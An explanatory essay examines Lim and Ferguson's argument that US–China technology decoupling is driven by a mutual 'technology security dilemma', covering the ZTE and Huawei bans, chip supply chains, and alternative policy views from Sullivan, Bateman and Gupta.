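# Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson on US–China Technology Decoupling

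## Who Lim and Ferguson are, and what happened to ZTE and Huawei

Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson are scholars of international relations. In 2019 and 2020 they argued that the United States and China were pulling their technology industries apart because each government's efforts to make itself safer made the other feel less safe. They called this a "technology security dilemma" and suggested a limited, negotiated separation, "conscious decoupling", as a way to live with it. They wrote during a trade war between the two countries. The US government had already cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its American suppliers and then restored its access, and in May 2019 it imposed restrictions on Huawei, a much larger Chinese telecommunications company.

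Lim works at the Australian National University in Canberra. According to his profile there, he joined in June 2015 with a doctorate from Princeton, and had earlier been a corporate lawyer, an associate to the Chief Justice of Australia's Federal Court and a researcher at the International Crisis Group. Ferguson was a doctoral candidate at the same university when they wrote together. He then held a research fellowship at the University of Tokyo, and is now an assistant professor in Hitotsubashi University's law school, according to its *Victor Ferguson* page. Both study economic coercion, in which one government restricts trade or investment to make another change its behaviour. Ferguson was still writing about it in November 2025, in a newspaper column on Chinese pressure against Japan that appears in the University of Tokyo's *Victor Ferguson* profile.

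Their argument runs through three texts, and only two of them are joint work:

1. An article by Lim on "technology war", from March 2019. Lim is the only author and thanks Ferguson for assistance, so an idea that appears only there belongs to Lim.
2. *Huawei and the U.S.-China Supply Chain Wars* (2019), by Lim and Ferguson, which the online magazine War on the Rocks ran on 30 May 2019, two weeks after the Huawei decisions. An earlier version had appeared in The Interpreter, a publication of the Lowy Institute in Sydney.
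3. The chapter *Conscious decoupling* (2019), by Lim and Ferguson. They dated the manuscript 31 October 2019, and ANU Press published it in April 2020 in a yearbook on China. It contains the full argument about the security dilemma, in only ten pages.

### Some terms, and where chips come from

In the chapter, Lim and Ferguson define decoupling as the unwinding of the economic ties that have bound the United States and China over four decades, especially but not only in high technology. It can stop well short of a complete break. Much of the technology at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a processor that is good enough for a data centre can also be used to simulate weapons.

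An export control is a legal limit on selling or transferring specified goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most commercial export controls. Its Entity List names organisations to which suppliers may send controlled items only under licence. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on the list. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

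A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off, or be forced to by their governments. The chip supply chain has several, and no country makes an advanced chip entirely by itself. American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm do much of the design. Most of the factories that make the chips, called fabs, are elsewhere. TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer of the most advanced processors, followed by Samsung in South Korea. The fabs depend on machines from a handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. AI depends on this whole chain because training a large model takes thousands of advanced processors doing an enormous number of simple calculations in parallel. A developer with fewer or older processors trains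 more slowly and pays more. Lim and Ferguson put China's imports in 2019 at about ninety percent of the chips it needed each year.

### ZTE, April to July 2018

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. It had shipped American-origin equipment to Iran and North Korea in breach of US sanctions and then lied to investigators about it. In March 2017 it agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties. The settlement also included a suspended "denial order", a ban that the US Commerce Department could activate if ZTE broke the terms within seven years.

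That took about a year. ZTE had told Commerce that it was disciplining the senior employees involved, but it had paid full bonuses to the people responsible and had not sent letters of reprimand, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). On 15 April 2018 the department activated the ban. A company under a denial order may not take part in any transaction that falls under US export rules, and nobody else may lawfully take part in such an export with it. This was close to fatal for ZTE because American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in its products, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

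On 13 May, however, President Trump tweeted that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working together to get ZTE back into business, as the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE* recounts. Commerce struck a new deal on 7 June and lifted the ban on 13 July. Under the settlement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its whole board and senior leadership, and accepted a compliance team, chosen by Commerce, for ten years.

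In April, Commerce said the ban on ZTE was a regulatory action unrelated to trade, and the company's false statements make that fairly believable. The way the ban ended is harder to explain as a purely legal matter. Lifting it was a key Chinese government demand during the trade dispute, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) noted, and Trump had publicly announced that he was working on a solution with China's leader. Whether or not the ban was a move in the trade war, Beijing had now seen an office in Washington bring a major Chinese company to a halt. In their chapter, Lim and Ferguson repeat the claim that ZTE would have folded if the ban had stayed, without vouching for it.

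### Keeping Huawei out of 5G

Huawei, also based in Shenzhen, is privately owned and much larger than ZTE. In *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (2022), Jill Gallagher, an analyst who writes for the US Congress, put its 2020 revenue at $138 billion. She wrote that it did business in more than 170 countries and was probably the world's largest maker of network equipment. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a report from a Washington technology-policy think tank, puts its 2024 revenue at $124 billion and describes its ties to the Chinese government as close. Huawei later became important in AI chips, but the dispute in 2018 was about mobile phone networks, specifically 5G, the fifth generation.

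Australia acted first, issuing guidance on 23 August 2018 about what a new telecommunications security law would require of carriers. The Australian Government (2018) explained that older networks keep sensitive functions, such as authentication, call routing and billing, in a protected "core", apart from the radios and other equipment at the "edge". A carrier that doubted a supplier could, in principle, use its radios but keep its equipment out of the core. In 5G, the sensitive functions gradually move outward until the distinction disappears. Officials reported finding no combination of technical controls that adequately dealt with the risk. They concluded that a carrier might fail in its legal duty if it used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government".

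No company's name appears in the 2018 guidance. Huawei posted on Twitter that the government had told it that Huawei and ZTE "have been banned" from providing 5G technology, as Engadget (2018) reported. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) repeats that no list of vendors or countries exists and leaves carriers to assess the risk. The 2018 guidance also contains no accusation that Huawei had spied on anyone. The worry was about what Beijing could order the company to do once its equipment was in place, and a clean record does little to settle that.

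The United States was slower than Australia to restrict private networks. At the time of the Australian decision, U.S. restrictions covered only the government's own staff, agencies and contractors, not private carriers spending their own money. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which the U.S. Department of Defense lists among its procurement rules, bars federal purchases of equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Huawei and U.S. Law* traces how Congress and the president extended these limits in 2019 and 2020 from federal spending to a broad set of private transactions.

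### The two measures of May 2019

On 15 May 2019 the Trump administration announced two measures that people often conflate but that do quite different things.

One was an executive order on purchases. Trump declared a national emergency over "foreign adversaries" who exploit weaknesses in communications technology, and gave the Commerce Department power to block purchases and uses of such technology in the United States (Federal Register 2019). The order named neither Huawei nor China. A transaction became illegal only once Commerce had determined that the technology came from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and that the deal posed an undue or unacceptable risk. The department had 150 days to write the rules. Lim and Ferguson wrote that month that the administration had "effectively barred" American companies from buying Huawei's equipment. That slightly overstates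 the order's legal effect at the time, though few people can have doubted that it was aimed at Huawei.

The other measure restricted sales to Huawei. Commerce put the company and sixty-eight of its affiliates, in twenty-six countries and territories, on the Entity List. Anyone who wanted to send them an item covered by US export rules then needed a licence, and officials would review each application with a "presumption of denial". Foreign firms whose products contained American components could need a licence too. Commerce's stated reason was a thirteen-count indictment in New York, which included charges of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence and obstructing justice. Commerce did not cite 5G or espionage. Lim and Ferguson write in the chapter that Washington targeted firms like Huawei "ostensibly" over sanctions and human rights. The word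 implies a hidden motive, which is plausible after ZTE, but they do little to prove it.

The chapter also misdates the ban on trading with Huawei, placing it in July 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security made its rule effective on 16 May 2019. Some sources give other dates because the press release came out on 15 May and the rule was formally published on 21 May, as International Trade Insights' *Huawei Targeted by Entity List Designation and Executive Order* (2019) explains. Lim and Ferguson had the date right in their own article of 30 May. The two-month error is small, but the order of events matters in an argument about governments reacting to one another. The same sentence of the chapter loosely calls ZTE and Huawei "chipmakers". Both are mainly equipment makers that buy chips in large numbers, although Huawei designs some of its own through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, which also went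 on the Entity List.

A government that refuses to buy from Huawei wants the company's equipment out of its own networks, where Beijing might use it for spying or sabotage. Huawei loses a customer but can still sell the same equipment to everybody else. Refusing to sell to Huawei takes away parts and software it needs for products it sells anywhere, including in China, but doesn't directly make anyone's network safer. It also costs the American suppliers revenue. Any country can refuse to buy, but refusing to sell hurts the target only if it can't easily get the product elsewhere, so Australia could do the first on its own while the United States could do both. Losing foreign parts also gives a company or country a strong reason to start making them itself, while a company shut out of one foreign market looks for other customers.

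Commerce softened the sales ban within days. On 20 May it issued a temporary 90-day licence for transactions needed to keep existing networks running and existing phones supported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) explains that carriers already relying on Huawei, including rural broadband networks in the United States, needed time to make other arrangements. The relief went largely to Huawei's customers, and components for new products still needed a special licence, with the same presumption of denial. Lim and Ferguson thought the easing was perhaps an admission of "initial overreach", though it left the more damaging half of the ban unchanged. Commerce repeatedly extended the licence, and the American Journal of Transportation's *DOC issues expected final 90-day extension of Temporary General License authorizations*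 reported a renewal that Commerce expected to be the last. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security added forty-six more affiliates to the list.

Companies had reacted before any of this was settled. Stock markets fell, and important suppliers in the United States and Britain announced limits on what they would sell to Huawei. In their May article, Lim and Ferguson also point to firms that were moving production out of China, but those cases are less relevant to Huawei. The Japanese printer maker Ricoh was avoiding tariffs, and Supermicro, a Californian hardware company, was responding to customers who feared espionage.

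The pressure soon spread beyond ZTE and Huawei. In August 2019 Trump, again on Twitter, "hereby ordered" American firms to look for alternatives to manufacturing in China. The next month, the White House was reported to be considering removing Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. By the time Lim and Ferguson finished their chapter at the end of October, Commerce had announced that it would blacklist another twenty-eight Chinese organisations, including firms working on artificial intelligence and voice recognition.

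## Why mutual insecurity drives technological separation

Lim and Ferguson explain this escalation with the security dilemma, a concept that international relations scholars developed during the Cold War. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Lim and Ferguson illustrate it with two neighbours who don't want to hurt anybody. One buys a gun for self-defence. The other doesn't know what the gun is for, so she buys one too, which gives the first neighbour more to worry about than before.

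In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) credits John Herz with coining the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The classic analysis is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis pointed out that people inside a country can protect themselves in ways that alarm only criminals, such as putting bars on their windows. A gun is different because its owner can also attack with it. States have no police force to call, and even a sincerely peaceful government can't bind its successors. For Jervis, the severity of the problem depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. Where defence is easier and looks different from offence, several states can be fairly safe at once.

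### Narrow and broad fears about technology

In the technology security dilemma, states compete through subsidies, takeovers, import bans and export controls instead of guns. Lim distinguishes between a narrow and a broad security logic behind governments' fears about technology.

The narrow logic is about control. An exporter fears that the buyer will put its technology to military use, and an importer fears that its supplier will cut it off. A single shipment of processors can raise both fears. An American official may worry that the chips could help simulate weapons, and a Chinese official that Washington could block the purchase, as it did with ZTE. The importer's fear is old. Jervis wrote that countries that are not self-sufficient try to secure their wartime supplies, and he thought this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He also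 noted that governments may resist growing economic ties because the ties give others leverage over them.

On the broad logic, economic strength is itself national security. The White House wrote in 2017 that "economic security is national security", and Lim and Ferguson stress that this covers far more activity than Cold War export controls, which the United States used to limit Soviet military power. A leading power that thinks this way can feel threatened just because a rival's companies win customers. Beijing also ties the economy to security, because the Communist Party owes some of its public support to economic growth. The Party had promised a "moderately well-off society" by 2021 and a fully developed country by 2049, which required the latest technology. American limits on Chinese technology firms can therefore look like threats to the Party's hold on power.

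In 1978, Jervis identified the problem with such broad definitions of security. He quoted a French spokesman from 1930 who included the world's respect and the nation's economic interests in security, and remarked that security in this sense "almost automatically has a competitive connotation". If security means being ahead in technology, two countries can't both have it, even though both can have a reliable supply of chips.

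Two games that Jervis used make the difference more exact, although applying them to technology trade is an inference and not something Lim and Ferguson do. Suppose each government can either keep technology trade open or restrict it, and ranks the four possible results from best (1) to worst (4):

| Result for a government | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep trade open | 1 | 2 |
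| It restricts while its rival stays open | 2 | 1 |
| Both restrict | 3 | 3 |
| It stays open while its rival restricts | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, a government restricts only if it expects its rival to do so, so enough trust keeps both sides from restricting. In a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, restricting is better whatever the rival does. If the game repeats, the two sides can still cooperate, but only if each expects that restricting now will hurt it later. The importer's narrow fear resembles the Stag Hunt, since a government that only wants reliable chips would rather keep buying them than spend billions on replacements. The broad logic is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a government that wants to be ahead gains most by protecting its own industry while its rival's market stays open.

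Lim expected the competition over technology to outlast the trade war, and these fears are a good reason to agree with him. A deal on tariffs would not make processors less useful for weapons research or China less dependent on foreign suppliers. Lim and Ferguson add that both parties in Washington wanted action, so the American measures, with the possible exception of some tariffs, were not peculiar to Trump. Besides the bans on companies, the measures included closer screening of Chinese investment in "critical technology" and new controls on exports of "emerging and foundational technologies".

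Lim also expected both governments to intervene more in their economies. Companies choose suppliers on price and quality and have little reason to consider the risk to their country, so a government that cares about that risk has to step in. Lim and Ferguson wrote in May 2019 that state intervention was familiar in Beijing and less so in Washington, but was gaining advocates there. They also saw a contradiction in American policy. The United States and its partners wanted China to rely more on markets and less on state planning, but Beijing had just learned from the Huawei restrictions how risky it was to rely on a market that Washington could close.

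### Chips: how the loop runs

The chapter has two worked cases, and semiconductors are the clearer one. Step by step, Lim and Ferguson describe this sequence:

1. China depends on imports for most of its advanced chips.
2. To end that dependence, Beijing sets up multibillion-dollar chip funds and encourages Chinese firms to buy foreign ones. Washington alleges industrial espionage as well.
3. The US government sees the funds and acquisitions as threats because chips have military uses and because it fears losing technological leadership to a peer. It objects to theft as a breach of global rules that costs it control of, and profit from, American inventions.
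4. Washington blocks acquisitions, indicts suspects and bans sales to ZTE and Huawei.
5. Beijing tries harder to become self-sufficient, which renews the American worries in step 3.

The bans confirmed a fear that China's leaders already had. In 2016 Xi Jinping called other countries' control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger", and in 2018 he made a similar point about AI.

Jervis's distinction between offence and defence helps explain why the loop is so hard to stop, though Lim and Ferguson do not draw on it. A fab that frees China from foreign suppliers can also serve the Chinese military or take customers from American firms, and a ban that keeps chips out of weapons can also bring down a phone maker. Stockpiling is perhaps the closest thing in this field to a purely defensive measure, but a stock of chips eventually runs out or goes out of date.

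Step 5 has the weakest support. Lim and Ferguson finished the chapter about five months after the Huawei ban and eighteen months after the ZTE ban. They write that Beijing "doubled down" on self-sufficiency, but they do not compare Chinese spending before and after the bans, and chip projects take years. In 2019 the step was a plausible prediction with some early evidence for it.

### National champions and the divided internet

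A national champion is a company that a government backs so that it can compete abroad. Lim and Ferguson's example is Huawei, which grew with state help. China may support such firms with subsidies, loans and cheap finance. This support gives Beijing influence over the firms, and the United States and Australia were reluctant to let Huawei run their 5G networks because they feared Beijing would use that influence for spying. Some Western commentators described the restrictions as attempts to "cripple" or "crush" Chinese firms. Beijing responded with more support, merged state-owned and private companies in strategic fields, and reasserted the state's central role in the economy. That brought the firms closer to the state, which is what had first worried foreign governments.

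If China succeeds in making its own chips, it has less reason to fear an American ban. But when it protects Huawei by drawing the company closer, it strengthens the case for keeping Huawei out, and in that respect this loop is worse than the one for chips. Part of the foreign fear doesn't depend on the loop, so less state support would have only partly eased it. Australia's worry in 2018 about what Beijing could order a vendor to do would apply even to a Chinese company that received no subsidies.

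The internet had divided earlier and for a different reason, a point Lim and Ferguson take from Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister. China's "Great Firewall" blocks politically sensitive material from abroad because the Party regards a free internet as incompatible with its system of government and possibly as a threat to its legitimacy. Beijing accepts the economic cost of doing without Facebook and Google. In his speech *The U.S.-China Trade War and the Threat to the Global Economy*, published by Asia Society, Rudd saw the same separation in digital payments, where China had used non-tariff barriers to limit American credit cards. He thought the separation of the two countries' telecommunications systems was also well under way, with both governments citing national security.

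Lim and Ferguson's example of the internet shows how broadly Beijing understands security, but it is a poor example of a spiral of mutual insecurity. China built the firewall because the open flow of information itself threatened the Party, not in reply to an American ban. Washington could have offered little to make the Party feel safe.

### Washington's account and Beijing's

Neither government describes the conflict as a security dilemma. Washington blames Chinese conduct. The White House Office of Trade and Manufacturing Policy's *How China's Economic Aggression Threatens the Technologies and Intellectual Property* (2018) opens by quoting a congressional commission, which says Beijing has a long-term industrial strategy "to ensure its global dominance". On this view, China wants its own companies to replace foreign ones, first at home and then abroad. Much of the argument centred on Made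 in China 2025, an industrial plan for high-technology manufacturing. The US Trade Representative's 2018 report on Chinese practices cited the plan 116 times, according to The Asia Group's *A Scorecard for Made in China 2025* (2025).

Lim and Ferguson report that Chinese officials consider American concerns overblown, misguided or in bad faith, and see US restrictions as containment, an effort to slow or stop China's rise. Many Chinese academics agree. Two weeks after the Huawei measures, the law professor Tian Feilong wrote in China-US Focus that American efforts to keep the company out of 5G networks were an attempt to reassert technological dominance.

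Each government thus regards its own conduct as defence and the other's as aggression. A security dilemma would produce this pattern, but so would a real aggressor with a good excuse. Jervis uses Dean Acheson to show how honest officials can misread an opponent. As US secretary of state in 1949, Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Someone who believes this will treat every objection to the treaty as evidence of aggressive plans. An American official who is sure that export controls threaten only China's military will likewise read China's drive for self-sufficiency as proof of bad intentions.

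### Made in China 2025 came before the bans

The most obvious objection to Lim and Ferguson is that China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology before the bans on ZTE and Huawei. The State Council published *Made in China 2025* on 8 May 2015, almost three years before the ban on ZTE and four before the one on Huawei. The plan aimed to make Chinese manufacturing more competitive, raise its share of world markets and reduce dependence on foreign goods. A Chinese government programme of 2006 had already set a target for reducing dependence on foreign technology, as the Beijing business school CKGSB recounts in its own *Made in China 2025*.

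So the American bans can't have caused the plan, and it is more accurate to say that the plan helped cause the bans. This fits the chapter, because Lim and Ferguson start their chip sequence with China's dependence and put industrial policy before the American response. Jervis's remarks on self-sufficiency also suggest that a dependent country can be afraid before anyone has threatened it. The dates rule out the idea that China would have been content to keep importing if Washington had left ZTE and Huawei alone. The bans may still have made Beijing push harder than it would have otherwise, but that is difficult to test because Beijing was already pushing.

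The plan also doesn't settle whether Beijing was motivated by insecurity or ambition. In the State Council's Chinese text, a sentence in the opening paragraph presents internationally competitive manufacturing as the necessary path to increasing national strength, safeguarding national security and building a world power, which could support either reading.

### Safety or dominance

A harder objection is that a security dilemma explains little if one side would seek dominance even when it felt safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) calls states "greedy" if they want to expand for reasons other than security. He cites Randall Schweller, who argues that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state exists. The practical danger, which Jervis himself warned about in 1978, is that a government will try to reassure a rival that isn't afraid. British leaders believed that misunderstanding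 had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, with disastrous results.

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, proposed some tests for whether a conflict is a security dilemma. Both sides should be preoccupied with defending themselves, regret the conflict, be open to ways of reducing it, and expand only when they think their own safety requires it. But he cautioned that behaviour alone rarely settles the question, since the same hostile act can come from fear of loss or hope of gain. Historians of the Cold War could also consult archives, while Lim and Ferguson had only public statements and a few years of policy. That evidence makes mutual fear plausible but doesn't rule out ambition.

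Specialists disagree about whether even the military side of the relationship is a security dilemma. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, deny that China, the United States and Taiwan are in one. In a 2024 essay, Glaser argues that the Taiwan dispute is, strictly speaking, over the political status quo, but that security-dilemma dynamics make it worse.

Lim and Ferguson do not discuss the problem of greedy states in the chapter. The best reply on their behalf, reconstructed from Glaser and Jervis, drops the assumption that fear must be the only motive. Glaser argues that many states, probably including China, are "mixed", meaning both greedy (wanting more than they have) and insecure. So even an ambitious Chinese government could respond to a chip ban out of fear, and the ban could make it more determined. On this reading, the technology security dilemma explains part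 of the separation, and ambition on either side explains the rest.

The reply can also account for an American wish to stay ahead. Jervis concluded that after the mid-1960s the leaders of both superpowers sought nuclear superiority because they had "nightmares of inferiority", not because they wanted political leverage. Their pursuit of superiority still kept both countries insecure. A United States that wants to lead in chips because it fears coming second would be in much the same position, so a government that wants to dominate an industry may still feel insecure.

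Trade measures may not be dangerous enough for the security dilemma to apply. Jervis wrote in 1978 that non-military instruments are rarely powerful enough to threaten a major state's vital interests, and a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. Losing Qualcomm's chips nearly put ZTE out of business, but it did not threaten China's survival. Lim and Ferguson's best answer is that the Party defines security broadly and treats a serious economic setback as a political danger. That makes Beijing's fear understandable, but it also means the dilemma depends heavily on how each government chooses to define its security.

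The security dilemma alone also can't explain why the United States and China tied their economies together for four decades and then began to separate them. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If so, it was present throughout, and something else must have changed. The most likely change is China's emergence as a major technological innovator, which Lim and Ferguson say the world recognised in 2018. While China was well behind, American companies could sell to it without Washington worrying much about technological leadership.

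The reconstructed reply weakens the hope that better understanding will end the conflict. Jervis distinguished ordinary mistrust from a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot achieve it, partly because of fears about relative power. If each government feels safe only when it is ahead, learning about the other's fears won't help much. Jervis thought mutual security in the nuclear case became possible only when leaders on both sides were willing to give up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that stopped the other from achieving it. Lim and Ferguson themselves say that in 2019 the United States intended to keep its technological lead.

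## How far to separate: a negotiated limit and its rivals

If mutual fear is driving the two countries apart, each government can slow the process by making the other less afraid. Scholars of the military security dilemma call this reassurance: a state takes credible steps to show a rival that it does not intend harm. Lim and Ferguson ask what reassurance would look like in trade and investment, where there is no arms control agreement to use as a model. They write that, given how bad relations were in late 2019, the steps they suggest are "not necessarily realistic policy proposals", and are meant partly to clarify the diagnosis.

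### What each government could offer

Beijing worries that Washington will cut off its supply of chips, so the US government could signal that it won't interfere with the markets that supply Chinese firms. Because a promise alone would mean little, Lim and Ferguson want Washington to bind itself through institutions, which the political scientist John Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint". They imagine rules with compulsory dispute settlement, as in the World Trade Organization (WTO), that outsiders such as the European Union and Japan would monitor and enforce. Because the Trump White House distrusted international bodies, they also offer a domestic alternative, in which Congress could pass laws to clarify when the government may intervene in markets for national security.

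Both routes soon looked worse. In December 2019, weeks after Lim and Ferguson finished the chapter, the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Congress mostly pushed the other way, repeatedly turning measures that a president could relax into permanent legal requirements, as Jon Bateman (2022) describes in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Such laws may give companies clarity, but they wouldn't reassure the Chinese government.

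Beijing would look for credible ways to limit its influence over firms such as Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and Baidu. Lim and Ferguson suggest that Huawei could list its shares on an American exchange, which would subject it to strict reporting rules. Chinese technology companies could also adopt OECD reporting standards and appoint independent directors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had floated the idea of licensing the company's 5G technology to non-Chinese firms.

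Licensing looks like the most useful of these, because a foreign licensee could build and maintain the equipment itself. Disclosure and independent directors help outsiders see who runs a company, but they wouldn't settle Australia's worry about orders from Beijing, which a director in Shenzhen could hardly refuse. When Lim and Ferguson suggested the listing, the White House was already considering removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. Bateman recounts that Beijing later pressed the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange.

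### Conscious decoupling

Lim and Ferguson admit that reassurance requires a "leap of faith", and they expect a full break to be devastatingly expensive. They propose conscious decoupling as a possible middle ground. The two governments would discuss where each feels most vulnerable, then both limit access to specific industries in those areas. Trade that worries neither government, such as farm goods and ordinary merchandise, would continue. They suggest starting with information technology and telecommunications networks, as Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution proposed in 2013. A treaty could set the terms, as an economic equivalent of the strategic arms limitation treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s.

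In May 2019, Lim and Ferguson used the phrase more loosely, counting the one-sided American action against Huawei as an example of conscious "decoupling". They thought that separating certain sectors might reduce tensions. In their view, "managed interdependence", which keeps economic ties while limiting those that create serious vulnerability, could come from a grand bargain or from each side's own piecemeal measures, but by October they were emphasising agreement between the two sides.

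Lim and Ferguson give the arms treaties a single sentence, and the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The 1972 agreements froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and restricted missile defences, and each side could check on the other by satellite because missile silos are easy to see from space. Chips are harder to monitor because they are small, companies sell them by the million, and customers can use them remotely without importing them. A bigger difference is that the arms agreements capped what each country could have, while conscious decoupling would cap what the two countries sell each other and leave both free to build as much as they like at home.

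Lim and Ferguson see other difficulties. The governments would have to agree on acceptable rules and a way to enforce them, which would require third parties to stay involved. Each government might also feel insecure about the negotiation itself.

Events in 2026 resemble half of their proposal. China Daily's *Sino-US trade gets reciprocal tariff cut boost* (2026) reports that in September the two governments published lists of goods for tariff cuts, worth about $30 billion each way. The Chinese list includes toys and home appliances, and the American list includes farm goods and medical devices. The gains are modest. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games* estimates that the cuts could raise each country's annual exports by roughly $10 to $11 billion.

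There is no matching agreement on sensitive technology. Washington tightened its chip rules by itself in November, and China's Commerce Ministry said this violated understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It is hard to say who is right because the two sides have no agreed judge. The presidents also agreed that month to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

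### The decoupling dilemma

Even a limited separation creates what Lim and Ferguson called the "decoupling dilemma" in May 2019. Cutting off Chinese firms gives Washington a tactical gain in security, but it is a strategic setback because it removes Beijing's reason to trust markets and liberalise. Lim and Ferguson asked whether Washington wanted to abandon, perhaps irreversibly, its decades-old project of drawing China into world markets, and warned that overcorrecting could cause the conflict that integration was supposed to prevent.

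How much this matters depends on whether China was ever going to liberalise. Lim and Ferguson concede that Western hopes may always have been unrealistic, given the Party's ideology and its need for domestic legitimacy. If so, Washington gave up little by acting against Huawei. The dilemma also helps explain why the reassurance steps are so difficult. A government that has just seen foreign suppliers abandon its biggest technology company is unlikely to loosen its control over that company.

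### Sullivan: as large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a different aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, but that this no longer suited the times. For certain foundational technologies, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, so he wasn't setting this goal for technology in general, although he also called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative.

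The best argument for this is that computing power feeds into nearly everything, including weapons. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the chip controls are mainly about AI. Training the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and experts expected the number to reach millions by 2030. At that scale, a modest disadvantage in each chip adds up to a very large one in cost and electricity. Sullivan also had recent evidence that controls could hurt. He said the restrictions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

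Sullivan has since defended the policy against the charge that it backfired. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he argues that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before Washington considered the controls, and that relaxing them would mean "voluntarily surrendering" one of America's most decisive advantages. He calls a complete break "unwise" and would leave trade in farm goods and basic household products alone. He favors a "small yard, high fence", with tight restrictions on a few technologies. He also wants cooperation on the worst risks, and cites a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

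Sullivan's list of things to leave open looks a lot like Lim and Ferguson's, but his fence has a different purpose. Conscious decoupling aims at a point where both governments feel safe enough to stop, while Sullivan's goal of a lead "as large as possible" has no such point. His reply about timing is correct, but it doesn't settle how much the controls sped Beijing up.

### Bateman: restrict little, and say so

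Bateman, a former Pentagon analyst, wrote in April 2022, before the chip controls of that October. He sorts the American debate into "restrictionists", who think technology ties mostly help China, "cooperationists", who think they mostly help the United States, and "centrists", and he sides with the centrists. He argues that Washington should put most of its effort into research, education and industry at home. Because those investments take years to produce results, it should use restrictions to gain time, but only where China is close to a unique, strategically significant and lasting advantage. In his view, smartphones and most AI software did not meet this test, but 5G equipment did, because networks run for many years and Huawei and ZTE seemed about to dominate them.

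He is especially worried about losing control. In July 2020 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of six Chinese researchers for hiding military ties, and more than a thousand others reportedly left the country. The department later dropped the charges against five of the six. Companies can also overreact, leaving early in case a ban comes later. Lim and Ferguson had already cited estimates that about thirteen percent of American companies operating in China had moved, or planned to move, some or all of their activity out.

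Bateman therefore wants Washington to keep its restrictions precise and to explain their purpose publicly, including to China. Washington can offer this reassurance without China's agreement, so it is much easier to start than a treaty. It is also easier to abandon, and Bateman acknowledges that American leaders struggle to make commitments that outlast a presidency. In January 2026 Washington reopened a path for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China while Congress was considering limits on remote access to advanced computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two moves sent "mixed signals" about US goals.

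### Gupta: controls that look like obstruction

Sourabh Gupta, a fellow at the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, argued for narrower controls in an East Asia Forum article of December 2019. By his count, the Trump administration's proposals would place off limits 28 categories of critical infrastructure, 14 of emerging technology and 10 of sensitive personal data. Gupta calls Beijing a strategic adversary as well as an economic partner and competitor, so he would keep some controls. He would confine them to "core technologies and essential security objectives" because broader ones push production overseas, encourage foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products, and invite retaliation.

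Gupta's sharpest complaint is about motive. Washington was denouncing Chinese state support while using export controls against China's most dynamic private 5G and AI companies. In Gupta's view, this signals that American actions are less about fair competition than about "thwarting China's rise". If Beijing believes that, it has no reason to change its industrial policy, because it would expect the restrictions anyway.

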